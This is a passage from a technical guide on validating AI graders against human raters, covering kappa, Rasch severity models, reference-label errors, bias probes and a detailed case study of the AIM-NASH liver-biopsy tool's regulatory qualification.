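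The objection does hold when kappas are compared across test runs. Comparing a kappa from a run where a tenth of the transcripts are deceptive with one from an earlier run where half were gives little evidence of whether the grader has improved. Publishing the whole table solves most of this problem because readers can then calculate agreement for each category. In the example, the people and the grader made 20 flags between them, of which 10 (50%) matched, and 180 passes, of which 170 (94%) matched. For larger panels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises checking each category's contribution to kappa separately.

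Because deceptive transcripts are rare, every coefficient is also imprecise. If the grader and the human raters had both flagged the same six transcripts instead of five, kappa would have been 0.56 instead of 0.44. A developer who wants a precise figure needs more deceptive transcripts, and can get them by drawing a much larger random sample or by deliberately including more suspicious cases and adjusting for this in the calculation.

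### Agreement across 21 graders

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI graders from nine companies on picking the better of two AI answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, the graders matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of cases, but their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.38 to 0.51.

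Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between percent agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which is probably wrong. They put chance agreement at about one in three, because a verdict can be "A", "B" or "tie". At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. But their percentages leave out the comparisons that people called a tie. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from ties, on which graders and people must agree far less often. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but kappa and percent agreement should be calculated on the same items.

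The ranking of graders also depended on the test set. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three test sets. A developer who picked a grader from one leaderboard could easily end up with one that performs badly on their own task.

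Some graders were very consistent but still biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 for repeatability, but when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position by 19 percentage points over an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same bias. Repeating a run cannot reveal this, because the grader repeats its bias too, so Norman and colleagues recommend always swapping the order. The preference for longer answers that earlier researchers had found to be a serious problem was close to zero in all 21 graders. However, Norman and colleagues used only one prompt template and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it.

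### Severity and the Rasch model

Correlation, the most common check on essay graders, cannot show whether a grader marks more harshly or leniently than humans. The twelve models in the ENEM study all had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but Sunkavalli found that their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

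Sunkavalli also used ASAP, a public collection of English essays, each marked by two trained people. In one set, 4% of all essays passed with the second marker but failed with the first. When an uncalibrated AI grader replaced the first marker, the figure was between 11% and 86%, depending on the model.

Examination boards have a standard tool for separating severity from quality. They need one because each marker usually sees only some of the essays, so a low average could mean a harsh marker or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both at once, provided the markers' batches overlap:

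log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = Q − S − D − T<sub>k</sub>

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater gives score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> the probability of the next lower score. Q is the quality of the essay, S the severity of the rater, D the difficulty of the competency, and T<sub>k</sub> the difficulty of the step from k−1 to k. Suppose one marker is equally likely to give an essay 80 or 120 on some competency. A marker one unit more severe has odds of 1 to 2.7 for the higher score, and so chooses it over the lower one 27% of the time. In Sunkavalli's data the models' severities spanned 2.7 units, which changes the odds about fifteenfold.

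The Rasch model is the simplest model in item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same answers. Other models in the theory also account for differences in how sharply raters separate good work from poor. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one of these to test an AI grader. They vary the prompt with typos, line breaks and synonyms, and compare the grader with human raters only if its use of the scale stays nearly the same.

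All these statistical models make assumptions. The many-facet version assumes that a marker is equally severe on every essay, and that sub-scores are independent once quality and severity are taken into account. Sunkavalli's data clearly violated the second assumption. But every AI model had marked every essay, so the results could be checked against plain averages, which ranked the AI models in the same order of severity.

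### Halo, compression and two null results

Researchers detect a halo effect by checking whether sub-scores still rise and fall together after the Rasch model has allowed for quality and severity. If they do, the model's assumption of independence is violated, and a general impression is probably colouring all the sub-scores. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the AI graders had more halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese essays marked by AI with English essays marked by people, under different rubrics. A reviewer pointed this out after the result was known, and Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human markers. In that comparison, no model had more halo than the worse of the two human markers. Sunkavalli now treats the question as open, and admits that the first result might not have been rechecked if it had favoured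 the AI graders.

A grader compresses marks toward the middle when it marks weak work too high and strong work too low. On the ENEM essays, the models marked the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These gaps may overstate the compression. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a human marker was unusually harsh, and any second rater, human or machine, would tend to mark them higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first human's marks and compared the AI graders with the second human. Compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Adding the same number of points to every essay cannot correct compression.

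Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses before collecting data, but only Sunkavalli's own records show the date, because the public copy was posted afterward. Two of the predictions failed, the first being that correcting for severity would change which graders look best. Sixteen pairs of models did swap places, but the largest change in weighted kappa was 0.029, and chance alone could have produced a change of 0.107. The test may have missed smaller real changes. Severity may therefore matter little when choosing which grader to buy, even though it matters a great deal when deciding who passes.

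The second failed prediction was "silent drift", in which a new version of a model becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with people stays the same. The severity did change in all five comparisons, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of them:

| Change of version | Average mark relative to people | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
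| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Weighted kappa rose when the new version's marks were closer to the human average and fell when they were further away. This partly follows from how weighted kappa is calculated, since a constant gap between two raters lowers it. The correlations hardly changed, so anyone checking only correlation would have missed the drift. A new version therefore needs a fresh comparison with human marks.

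A registered claim about accuracy also failed. On three of the four English sets, even the best model's errors were larger than the differences between the two trained markers. Severity explains only part of this. In the ENEM marks, 17% of the variation came from differences in severity between models. Another 14% came from particular models marking particular essays unusually high or low, which calibration cannot correct. At the ENEM pass mark, calibration reduced the harsh model's false fails to 10% of essays, but the model also wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter were still misclassified.

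### Which cases are hard

A grader can also agree with people on average but find different items hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 fairly small AI models. They treated a summary as hard to judge if its ratings still varied widely after accounting for its quality and the raters' severity. When they compared only the three experts with the larger AI models, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but their estimates of difficulty correlated at only 0.09. The AI graders had most trouble judging whether a summary's facts matched the article, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

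This matters for the common plan of letting the machine grade the easy cases and sending the doubtful ones to a person. Yeadon and colleagues tested a version of this plan that used disagreement among five AI graders as the sign of doubt. On the school and textbook questions, sending people the 20% of answers on which the graders disagreed most would have caught 59% of the total marking error. On essays, this method did worse than choosing answers at random. Disagreement seems to be a useful warning when each question has one correct answer, because then at least one of the graders must be wrong.

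### When the human marks are poor

The same physics study contains the clearest case of a grader that seems to agree with people but doesn't. Five experienced markers each marked 60 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five AI models then marked the same scripts without help and were much harsher, averaging 52 out of 100 against the markers' 66. A marking guide barely changed this. The researchers then added five example scripts with their human marks to the prompt and tested the models on the other 55. The models' average rose to 64, and their combined mark was 3.2 points from the average human mark, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8 points.

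Although the AI looks better than the people on these figures, its marks had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the human average, so they were almost unrelated to which scripts the markers preferred. It had learned from the examples where marks usually fall. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate the problem with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the distribution perfectly but ranks every pair of essays wrongly.

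The comparison with 6.8 points was also unfair, because an average of five markers varies much less than a single marker's score. A rough calculation from the published spread of marks suggests that a program that gave every script 66 would have missed the human average by only two or three points, which is closer than the AI came.

The study cannot show whether the models can judge essays, because the human markers hardly agreed with each other either, and nothing else in it establishes which essays are good. The average rank correlation between markers was 0.05, and the ICC for a single marker was 0.035. The average of five such markers has a reliability of only about 0.15, so even a grader that knew the true quality of every script would correlate with it at no more than about 0.4. The same models did well on tasks with firmer standards. Their rank correlations with people were between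 0.72 and 0.85 on the school and textbook questions, even without the solutions, and above 0.83 on students' scientific plots for the three models that could read images.

Adding markers could help, but at this level of agreement it would take more than 60 per script to reach a reliability of 0.7. A clearer rubric and training for the markers would probably help more. If neither works, the developer should drop the claim that the score measures quality, whether humans or an AI assign it. This is why Yeadon and colleagues advise checking that human markers agree before asking whether an AI can replace them.

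### When the reference is wrong

Even careful experts make mistakes, and each mistake in the reference labels counts against a grader that got the item right. As AI systems improve, these label mistakes make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which the contributing experts had solved themselves. *TheoPhysEval* tested AI systems as solvers, not graders, but its answer key served as the reference labels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched the AI's answer. The AI's final score was 49 out of 50.

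Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists review six widely used physics tests. On the three built from public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong at every attempt. The model was at fault in four. In the rest, the question or the reference answer was defective, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same value.

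Corrections of this kind can raise scores too much. For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions the model seemed to have failed, so a wrong answer that happened to match a wrong answer key would still count as correct. The corrected scores also leave out questions the physicists could not fix. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the corrected score covers only 116 of the 202 questions.

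A developer checking a deception grader can use the same idea with better safeguards. In the first example above, the people and the grader disagreed on ten transcripts. Suppose senior reviewers recheck those ten without knowing which label came from the grader. They uphold four of the grader's five extra flags and overturn two of the five flags that only the people had made. The grader's kappa against the corrected labels is 0.80, up from 0.44. The reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the 90 transcripts on which everyone agreed, since the people and the grader may have made the same mistakes.

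### Disagreement that is not error

Some disputes remain after a second look. If a rater overlooked a line in the log, pointing it out will settle the matter, but two careful people can read the same log and still differ on whether an ordinary user would have come away with a false belief. Physics grading has such cases too. In two of the TheoPhysEval problems, Chandra and colleagues found that the question left a convention unspecified, so they changed the key to accept the different choices the AI systems had made. In the physics marking study, one question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. All five AI graders gave full marks to an answer that counted the water but left out the air above it, while the human mark was zero. The textbook's answer includes the air, but a student could reasonably have read the question as asking only about the water.

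Forcing one label onto items on which competent raters disagree distorts the comparison. Suppose 60% of competent raters would label each transcript in a group "deceptive" and 40% would not. Two raters picked at random agree on 52% of the transcripts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A grader that always gives the majority's label agrees with a random rater on 60%, so it appears better than a human rater even though the question has no right answer. Some of GPT-5's advantage over individual raters in the GABRIEL tests may come from this effect.

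The developer should keep every rater's label, not just the majority's, and report the grader's results on unanimous and split items separately. If the grader disagrees with unanimous raters, either it or they have probably made an error, which is worth tracing. On split items, a grader that answers "cannot tell", or whose labels divide about as the raters' do, may be describing the transcripts more accurately than one that always sides with the majority. If there are enough split items to change the decision, the definition needs another clause before anyone can say how accurate the grader is.

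## A complete validation: the AI reader of liver biopsies in drug trials

Pathologists often disagree about the same liver biopsy, which can hide whether a drug works. PathAI, a company in Boston, built AIM-NASH to make pathologists' scores more consistent. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved the tool in February 2025, and the FDA followed on December 8. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) contains the agency's reasoning and most of the results. The agency also published PathAI's answers to its objections, so outsiders can follow nearly the whole case.

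### Why trials wanted a machine reader

Pathologists score a MASH biopsy on four features. On one slide they grade steatosis (fat) from 0 to 3, lobular inflammation (clusters of immune cells) from 0 to 3, and ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2. The sum of these three grades is the activity score. On a second slide with a different stain, they stage fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. Many trials admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis of stage 2 or 3, and count a fall of one fibrosis stage as a success. A one-point disagreement can therefore change whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a responder.

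EMA cites a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues in which three pathologists scored biopsies from a drug trial. The figures are weighted kappas with linear weights, which means that a gap of two grades costs twice as much as a gap of one:

| Feature | Two pathologists | Same pathologist twice |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Ballooning | 0.52 | 0.49 |
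| Fibrosis | 0.48 | 0.68 |

On average, two pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage 51% of the time. For inflammation, pathologists agreed less with their own earlier scores than with a colleague's.

EMA regards this study as something of a worst case because experts in older studies had reached kappas as high as 0.84 for fibrosis, but those kappas aren't comparable with this study's. PathAI first told EMA that the older studies had also used linear weights, then found that they had used a version of kappa that tends to give higher values. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* to EMA's second list of questions, from January 2024, corrects the error, but EMA's published opinion still contains the original statement. In a comparison of two expert panels, the same fibrosis scores gave a kappa of 0.71 with linear weights and 0.82 with squared weights.

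Ballooning is hard to score because experts don't share a definition of it. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), its answer to EMA's first list, describes a study in which specialists marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide but all agreed on only one cell. PathAI also describes a bias at enrolment, when scores for borderline biopsies tend to move toward whatever value lets the patient into the trial.

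### How AIM-NASH scores a slide

The tool works in two steps. In the segmentation step, neural networks classify every pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooning, scar tissue, artefact or something else. PathAI trained them on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. The networks produce a coloured overlay that a pathologist can switch on to see where the tool found each feature.

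In the scoring step, another kind of neural network, which works on graphs of connected regions, turns the overlay into grades. It learned from scores that ten expert pathologists had given to whole slides. During training, it estimated each expert's bias as a separate set of numbers, which it leaves out when grading new slides. Like the Rasch model for essay markers, this method can remove differences among the ten experts but not an error they all share.

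The training slides came mostly from patients sick enough to enter trials. Only 5% of the slides used for fibrosis scoring were at stage 0, and 13% were at stage 1. PathAI compensated by showing the model the rare stages more often.

### Two routes to qualification

When a regulator qualifies a tool, it approves the tool for a stated context of use, separately from any one drug. EMA's committee can then accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later applications, according to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*, a repost of the agency's announcement. PathAI asked EMA for advice on its plans and received it in November 2021. It submitted results in June 2023 and answered two lists of questions. The committee adopted its opinion after a public consultation.

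Under the FDA's three-stage procedure, the developer sends a letter of intent, then a qualification plan with the validation methods, existing data and known gaps, and finally a full qualification package. PathAI sent its letter in April 2020 and revised its plan several times after comments from the agency. The title of PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* described the scores as a "surrogate endpoint". EMA later agreed to a more modest context of use, as a measure of disease activity. The main validation studies therefore compare the tool with pathologists and do not establish whether biopsy scores predict patients' health.

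### The 0.1 margin

PathAI's tool had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The test compared how well the tool and pathologists agreed with a reference panel, measured by weighted kappa, with a margin of 0.1. The tool would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa (tool minus pathologists) lay entirely above −0.1. A slightly worse tool can therefore pass if the study is large enough to rule out a shortfall of 0.1 or more.

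PathAI gave two reasons for choosing 0.1. First, people usually describe kappas in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, so 0.1 is half a band. Second, when three experts scored the same slides, the kappas of the three pairs differed by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. A shortfall of 0.1 would be about as large as the difference in kappa between one pair of experts and another.

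EMA accepted both reasons, but they are fairly weak. The bands are only a convention. The spread among experts makes a wider margin look acceptable the more they disagree, although the tool is meant to solve the problem of their disagreement. The same margin is also much more lenient for some features than for others. In the final study, individual pathologists had a kappa of 0.67 for steatosis and 0.30 for inflammation, so a loss of 0.1 would be about a seventh of their agreement on steatosis and a third of their agreement on inflammation. A better justification would be an estimate of how many more patients a trial would need to detect a drug's effect if kappa fell by 0.1.

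### Tests before the lock

PathAI first tested the trained models on 632 cases from a trial it hadn't used for training. EMA's summary refers to predefined criteria for this test, but EMA acknowledges later in the opinion that PathAI had not documented any beforehand.

The held-out test had written criteria. PathAI took slides from two more trials, about 50 for each fibrosis stage, and three pathologists scored them. The tool's agreement with their consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for steatosis, 0.50 for inflammation, 0.49 for ballooning and 0.70 for fibrosis. The pathologists' average kappa with each other was lower on every feature, ranging from 0.39 to 0.65. This comparison favoured the tool, because a consensus of three pathologists varies less than one pathologist's scores.

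After this test PathAI locked the tool, which in EMA's usage means PathAI stopped training it. The software still changed. PathAI moved from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 during the held-out test, judged the change low-risk and did not repeat the test. Three more versions followed, which PathAI also classed as low-risk, partly after rerunning a limited number of slides. It also checked, on 20 cases, that the tool gave the same scores on the online platform that trials would use as it had during development.

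The next study tested the platform without the AI. Three pathologists scored 159 cases on screen and, after a break of at least two weeks, under the microscope. They agreed with a reference panel on who had the disease 74.3% of the time on screen and 74.5% with glass slides, a difference well within the margin of five percentage points. PathAI had to show this because otherwise nobody could tell whether a later error came from the AI or the scan.

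### The tool on its own

For the analytical validation, PathAI ran the tool without a pathologist on 607 samples from three trials, none of which it had used before. Two expert pathologists scored each sample, and a third settled any differences without knowing how they had disagreed. Two such panels shared the work. At least three other pathologists then scored each sample individually. PathAI compared the tool's scores and these individual pathologists' scores with the same panel verdict, which avoids the flaw in the held-out test.

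| Feature | Tool, kappa | Individual pathologists, kappa | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
| Ballooning | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The tool passed on all four features, and its ballooning scores were clearly closer to the panel's than the individual pathologists' scores were. Steatosis passed by 0.005. EMA objected that PathAI had left out slides without a score, so PathAI filled in the missing scores with assumed values and recalculated the results. When it assumed that every missing score favored the individual pathologists, the result for steatosis became borderline (p = 0.052).

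PathAI also measured repeatability and reproducibility on about 150 slides. It aimed to show agreement significantly above 85%, a threshold it chose because published agreement among pathologists is lower. In the repeatability test, one laboratory scanned the same slides on three different days, and the tool gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. In the reproducibility test, three laboratories scanned the slides, and agreement was 86% for steatosis, 85% for inflammation, 91% for ballooning and 87% for fibrosis. Only the ballooning result was significantly above 85%, so the tool failed the reproducibility test on the other three features.

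Pathologists did far worse in the same study, agreeing with each other on 45% to 70% of grades. The AI gave identical scores when it read the same image repeatedly, so the variation in its scores between laboratories must have come from the scanning. PathAI recommended that laboratories standardise their procedures, and argued that in a real trial a pathologist could ask for a new scan. EMA accepted this argument, although PathAI had not repeated the three-laboratory test with a pathologist involved.

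A separate study of the overlays also missed its target on one feature, ballooned cells. Three pathologists judged whether the overlays marked enough of these cells. They approved 87% of the time, but the lower bound of the confidence interval was 83%, below the required 85%. One pathologist had counted a type of cell as ballooned that the other two and the tool had not. EMA concluded that the study had formally failed but that this hardly affected the tool's validity, since the overlays are only a visual aid.

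### The tool with a pathologist

The clinical validation tested the tool as trials would use it. PathAI enrolled 1,501 cases from three trials and used the same kind of reference panel. At least three of eight pathologists scored each case by hand. Six other pathologists reviewed the tool's scores, and each case received one final assisted score.

| Feature | Tool alone, kappa | Tool with pathologist, kappa | Individual pathologists, kappa | Difference, assisted minus individual (95% interval) |
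|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The assisted scores were non-inferior on every feature and superior on inflammation and ballooning. They also agreed more closely with the panel on whether the disease had resolved, a common trial endpoint (a kappa of 0.53 against 0.37). The advantage on inflammation calls for some caution, because the individual pathologists' kappa had dropped from 0.40 in the analytical study to 0.30, while the tool's was almost unchanged. When EMA asked about the drop, PathAI pointed to the larger and more varied set of cases.

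The assisted and individual pathologists had similar kappas for fibrosis, but their errors were distributed differently across the stages. PathAI reported the results by stage at EMA's request. The reference panel had put 170 biopsies at stage 1. The assisted pathologists agreed on 35% of these, and the individual pathologists on 60%. Of the other assisted scores, 34 were too low and 77 too high. At stage 3, the assisted pathologists identified more of the panel's cases (79% against 67%), but they also put more biopsies from other stages there. EMA left open whether this pattern was due to chance. That seems unlikely for stage 1, since the confidence interval for the gap in agreement runs from 18 to 34 percentage points.

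Such errors could admit patients with mild scarring to a trial meant for stages 2 and 3, or hide an improvement from stage 2 to stage 1. PathAI checked for the second problem in patients who had biopsies before and after treatment. Fibrosis improved in 21% of patients by the panel's scores. The assisted scores gave 24%, as did the individual pathologists' scores on average, so the tool did not seem to miss improvements overall. But the analysis combined treated patients with those on placebo, so it can't show whether the tool preserves the difference between the two groups, which a trial has to measure.

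### What the approval covers

EMA's context of use limits the tool to phase 2 and 3 trials in MASH, where it may help select patients and evaluate results based on biopsies. A single central pathologist has to check that the sample is adequate, look for other disease, and accept or reject each of the four scores. Laboratories must scan the slides with the Aperio AT2 because PathAI validated no other scanner. EMA's approval doesn't cover the final diagnosis of cirrhosis as a trial outcome, since the studies weren't designed to confirm it. The FDA has not cleared the tool for diagnosing patients outside trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images*.

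The European qualification covers only the locked version. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a company that uses AIM-NASH in a trial must document every later change to the tool, even minor ones, when it applies to sell its drug. Major changes may require a new qualification. PathAI's examples of a major change include new equipment, new features and a different context of use. EMA worried that many small changes could add up to a large one, and asked who would notice. PathAI replied that it assesses each change together with all those made since its last submission.

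### How much a pathologist can change

Both agencies rely on the pathologist as a safeguard. FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. But under the procedure that EMA reviewed, a pathologist who thinks the AI's grade is wrong by one point has to accept it. The pathologist can reject the grade only if the difference is two points or more, and the slide then goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score stands.

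In the clinical validation, pathologists disagreed with the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in 0.3% to 1.8%. Because they could override a grade only if they disagreed by at least two points, they could correct fewer than one in ten of the grades they disagreed with. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so no grade is two points away from 1, and a pathologist can never override a 1. The reference panel gave that grade to about half the samples in the analytical study.

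PathAI justifies the rule by saying that letting pathologists correct the tool freely would bring back the inconsistency it is meant to remove. That is a reasonable tradeoff, but it means the pathologist mostly checks samples, not grades. Adding a pathologist changed the kappas by at most 0.02, which confirms this. When EMA asked for data to justify the supervision, PathAI answered that a new drug or staining method might cause the algorithm to make errors, and that the tool isn't trained to judge whether a sample is adequate or to spot other diseases. Those are good reasons to keep a pathologist, but the validation did not test how well pathologists catch such problems.

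The rule also affects how to interpret agreement among assisted pathologists. When several of them reviewed the same 79 slides, their kappas with each other were between 0.91 and 1. They had all started from the same score and could rarely change it, so they would have agreed nearly as well even if the score had been wrong.

### Who the tool is compared with

EMA told PathAI that the comparison with individual pathologists could be "considered supportive only". Trials often use panels of three, and AIM-NASH with one pathologist would replace the panel. PathAI therefore combined its individual readers' scores into a second panel, taking the majority grade or, if all three differed, the middle one. It then compared this panel with the reference:

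| Feature | Tool with pathologist, kappa | Panel of three, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.676 | 0.743 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.422 | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fibrosis | 0.655 | 0.719 |

The tool stayed within the margin of 0.1 on all four features, but the panel was closer to the reference on three of them. EMA's committee described the tool as less variable than a consensus of three pathologists when it announced its decision, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease*. The repeatability results make that plausible, but it does not mean that the tool is more accurate than a panel. On fibrosis, which decides many trials, the tool was probably somewhat less accurate.

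The tool counts as accurate when its scores are close to those of a panel of liver pathologists, but it is supposed to correct inconsistency among liver pathologists. PathAI drew the reference panels, the comparison readers and the experts who trained the scoring model largely from its own network. If the tool has learned the panel's habits, sharing them raises its measured accuracy. PathAI points out that two cautious pathologists would settle on lower ballooning grades than two less cautious ones. The tool's superiority on ballooning may therefore be partly due to having a similar threshold to this panel's.

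The best reply is that a trial needs consistency more than a perfect definition. If the tool sets the threshold for ballooning slightly too low, it does so for treated and untreated patients, before and after treatment, so the comparison between the groups stays fair. Human readers can't guarantee that consistency. The reply fails if a drug changes how liver tissue looks in a way that affects the tool's scores but not the disease. The validation included several kinds of drug, so this is less of a worry for similar drugs, but it provides little evidence about a new kind.

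### Re-reading finished trials

PathAI also supplied results from five finished trials that it or its partners had rescored with the algorithm alone. These results are the most direct evidence of how the tool affects a trial's conclusions, but they don't test the approved procedure, which includes a pathologist.

In most of the trials, the conclusion stayed the same. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, the central pathologist found that the activity score improved by at least two points in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. With the tool, the figures were 41% and 19%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tool's was smaller and had a higher p-value (0.033 against 0.004). The drug's phase 3 trial also succeeded with either method, and the tool again gave somewhat lower response rates in all groups. That comparison covered about 780 of the 966 patients,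 and EMA could not tell how they were selected.

For semaglutide, the tool's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response than the pathologists' scores, but smaller effects at the lower doses. In a second semaglutide trial, in patients with cirrhosis, the tool recorded fewer improvements in fat, inflammation and ballooning in both groups than the pathologists did, and the drug still showed no effect on fibrosis. EMA was somewhat reassured that the differences went in both directions, because scores that always favoured the drug would be suspect. However, five trials are enough to rule out only a fairly large bias towards the drug.

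The result changed most in FALCON 1, a trial of pegbelfermin in patients with stage 3 fibrosis. The tool's scores showed a statistically significant difference between the drug and placebo, but the central pathologist's scores did not. The tool may have removed noise that had hidden a real effect, as PathAI would expect. Or it may have found a difference that doesn't matter for patients, or one that arose by chance. Settling this would take evidence on whether the patients the tool counted as responders stayed healthier, because the dispute is about which biopsy scores to believe and more of them would not resolve it.

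## Finding the grader's errors and correcting the result

PathAI kept the tissue the same, changed the laboratory, and found that scanning affected AIM-NASH's scores. The same method works for a language model that grades text. The developer changes one thing that should not affect the reading, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the reading changes. Researchers call these tests bias probes, and most need no human labels because the reading should stay the same. They reveal which errors a grader makes, but correcting a published figure for those errors requires human labels.

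### Changing what should not matter

The simplest test is a blank input, such as an empty transcript or two identical answers. If the grader still reports deception or picks a winner, something other than the evidence is producing its scores.

If a grader compares two answers, the developer swaps their order to test whether position affects the verdict. Among the 21 graders that Norman and colleagues tested, the net preference for one position ranged from 0.2 to 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released a month apart, scored 0.2 and 12.5 points. A grader with a low net preference can still be inconsistent, since it may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. GPT-4o-mini had a net preference of less than 5 points, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude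 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. The developer therefore has to run the test on its own material.

To test whether the grader prefers longer answers, the developer pads an answer with sentences that add nothing and has the grader score both versions. Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in length between two answers with the grader's verdict. This is less direct, because the longer answer sometimes wins by being better.

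Rewording the prompt is harder because the new wording has to specify the same task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave AI models a multiple-choice test with five versions of the instructions. Average accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% under four of them. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the uncertainty due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, although little of that increase would have come from the models' sensitivity to wording.

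The last common probe checks whether a grader favours its own model family. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *UDA* that graders systematically favour certain outputs, such as their own, and that this skews rankings. A high score for an answer from the same family does not by itself show bias, since the answer may be good. The developer needs scores for the same answers from at least one other company's grader, and preferably from people as well.

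A grader that gave every transcript the same label would pass all of these probes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both whether a verdict stays the same after irrelevant changes and whether it changes after relevant ones. They prove that neither property can be inferred from the other. For a deception grader, a relevant change would be deleting the sentence in which the assistant admits that three tests failed.

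### The Judge Datasheet

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) combines several probes into the Judge Datasheet, a standard report on a grader that compares two answers and may declare a tie. For each of ten tasks, the researchers made a checklist of required elements and built a ladder of answers of similar length. Each answer contained everything in the one below it plus one more element, so the higher answer was better by construction. They also made pairs of answers with the same elements in different words, for which the right verdict is a tie, and showed every pair in both orders.

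The datasheet reports these quantities:

- Dark current is the share of verdicts on blank or identical pairs that name a winner. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in complete darkness.
- Raw false preference is the share of verdicts on equally good, differently worded answers that name a winner.
- Stable cross-sensitivity is the share of those equal pairs on which the grader picks the same answer in both orders, so that the wording seems to decide.
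- Positional false preference is the share on which it picks the same position in both orders.
- Target sensitivity is the share of verdicts on unequal pairs that pick the better answer.
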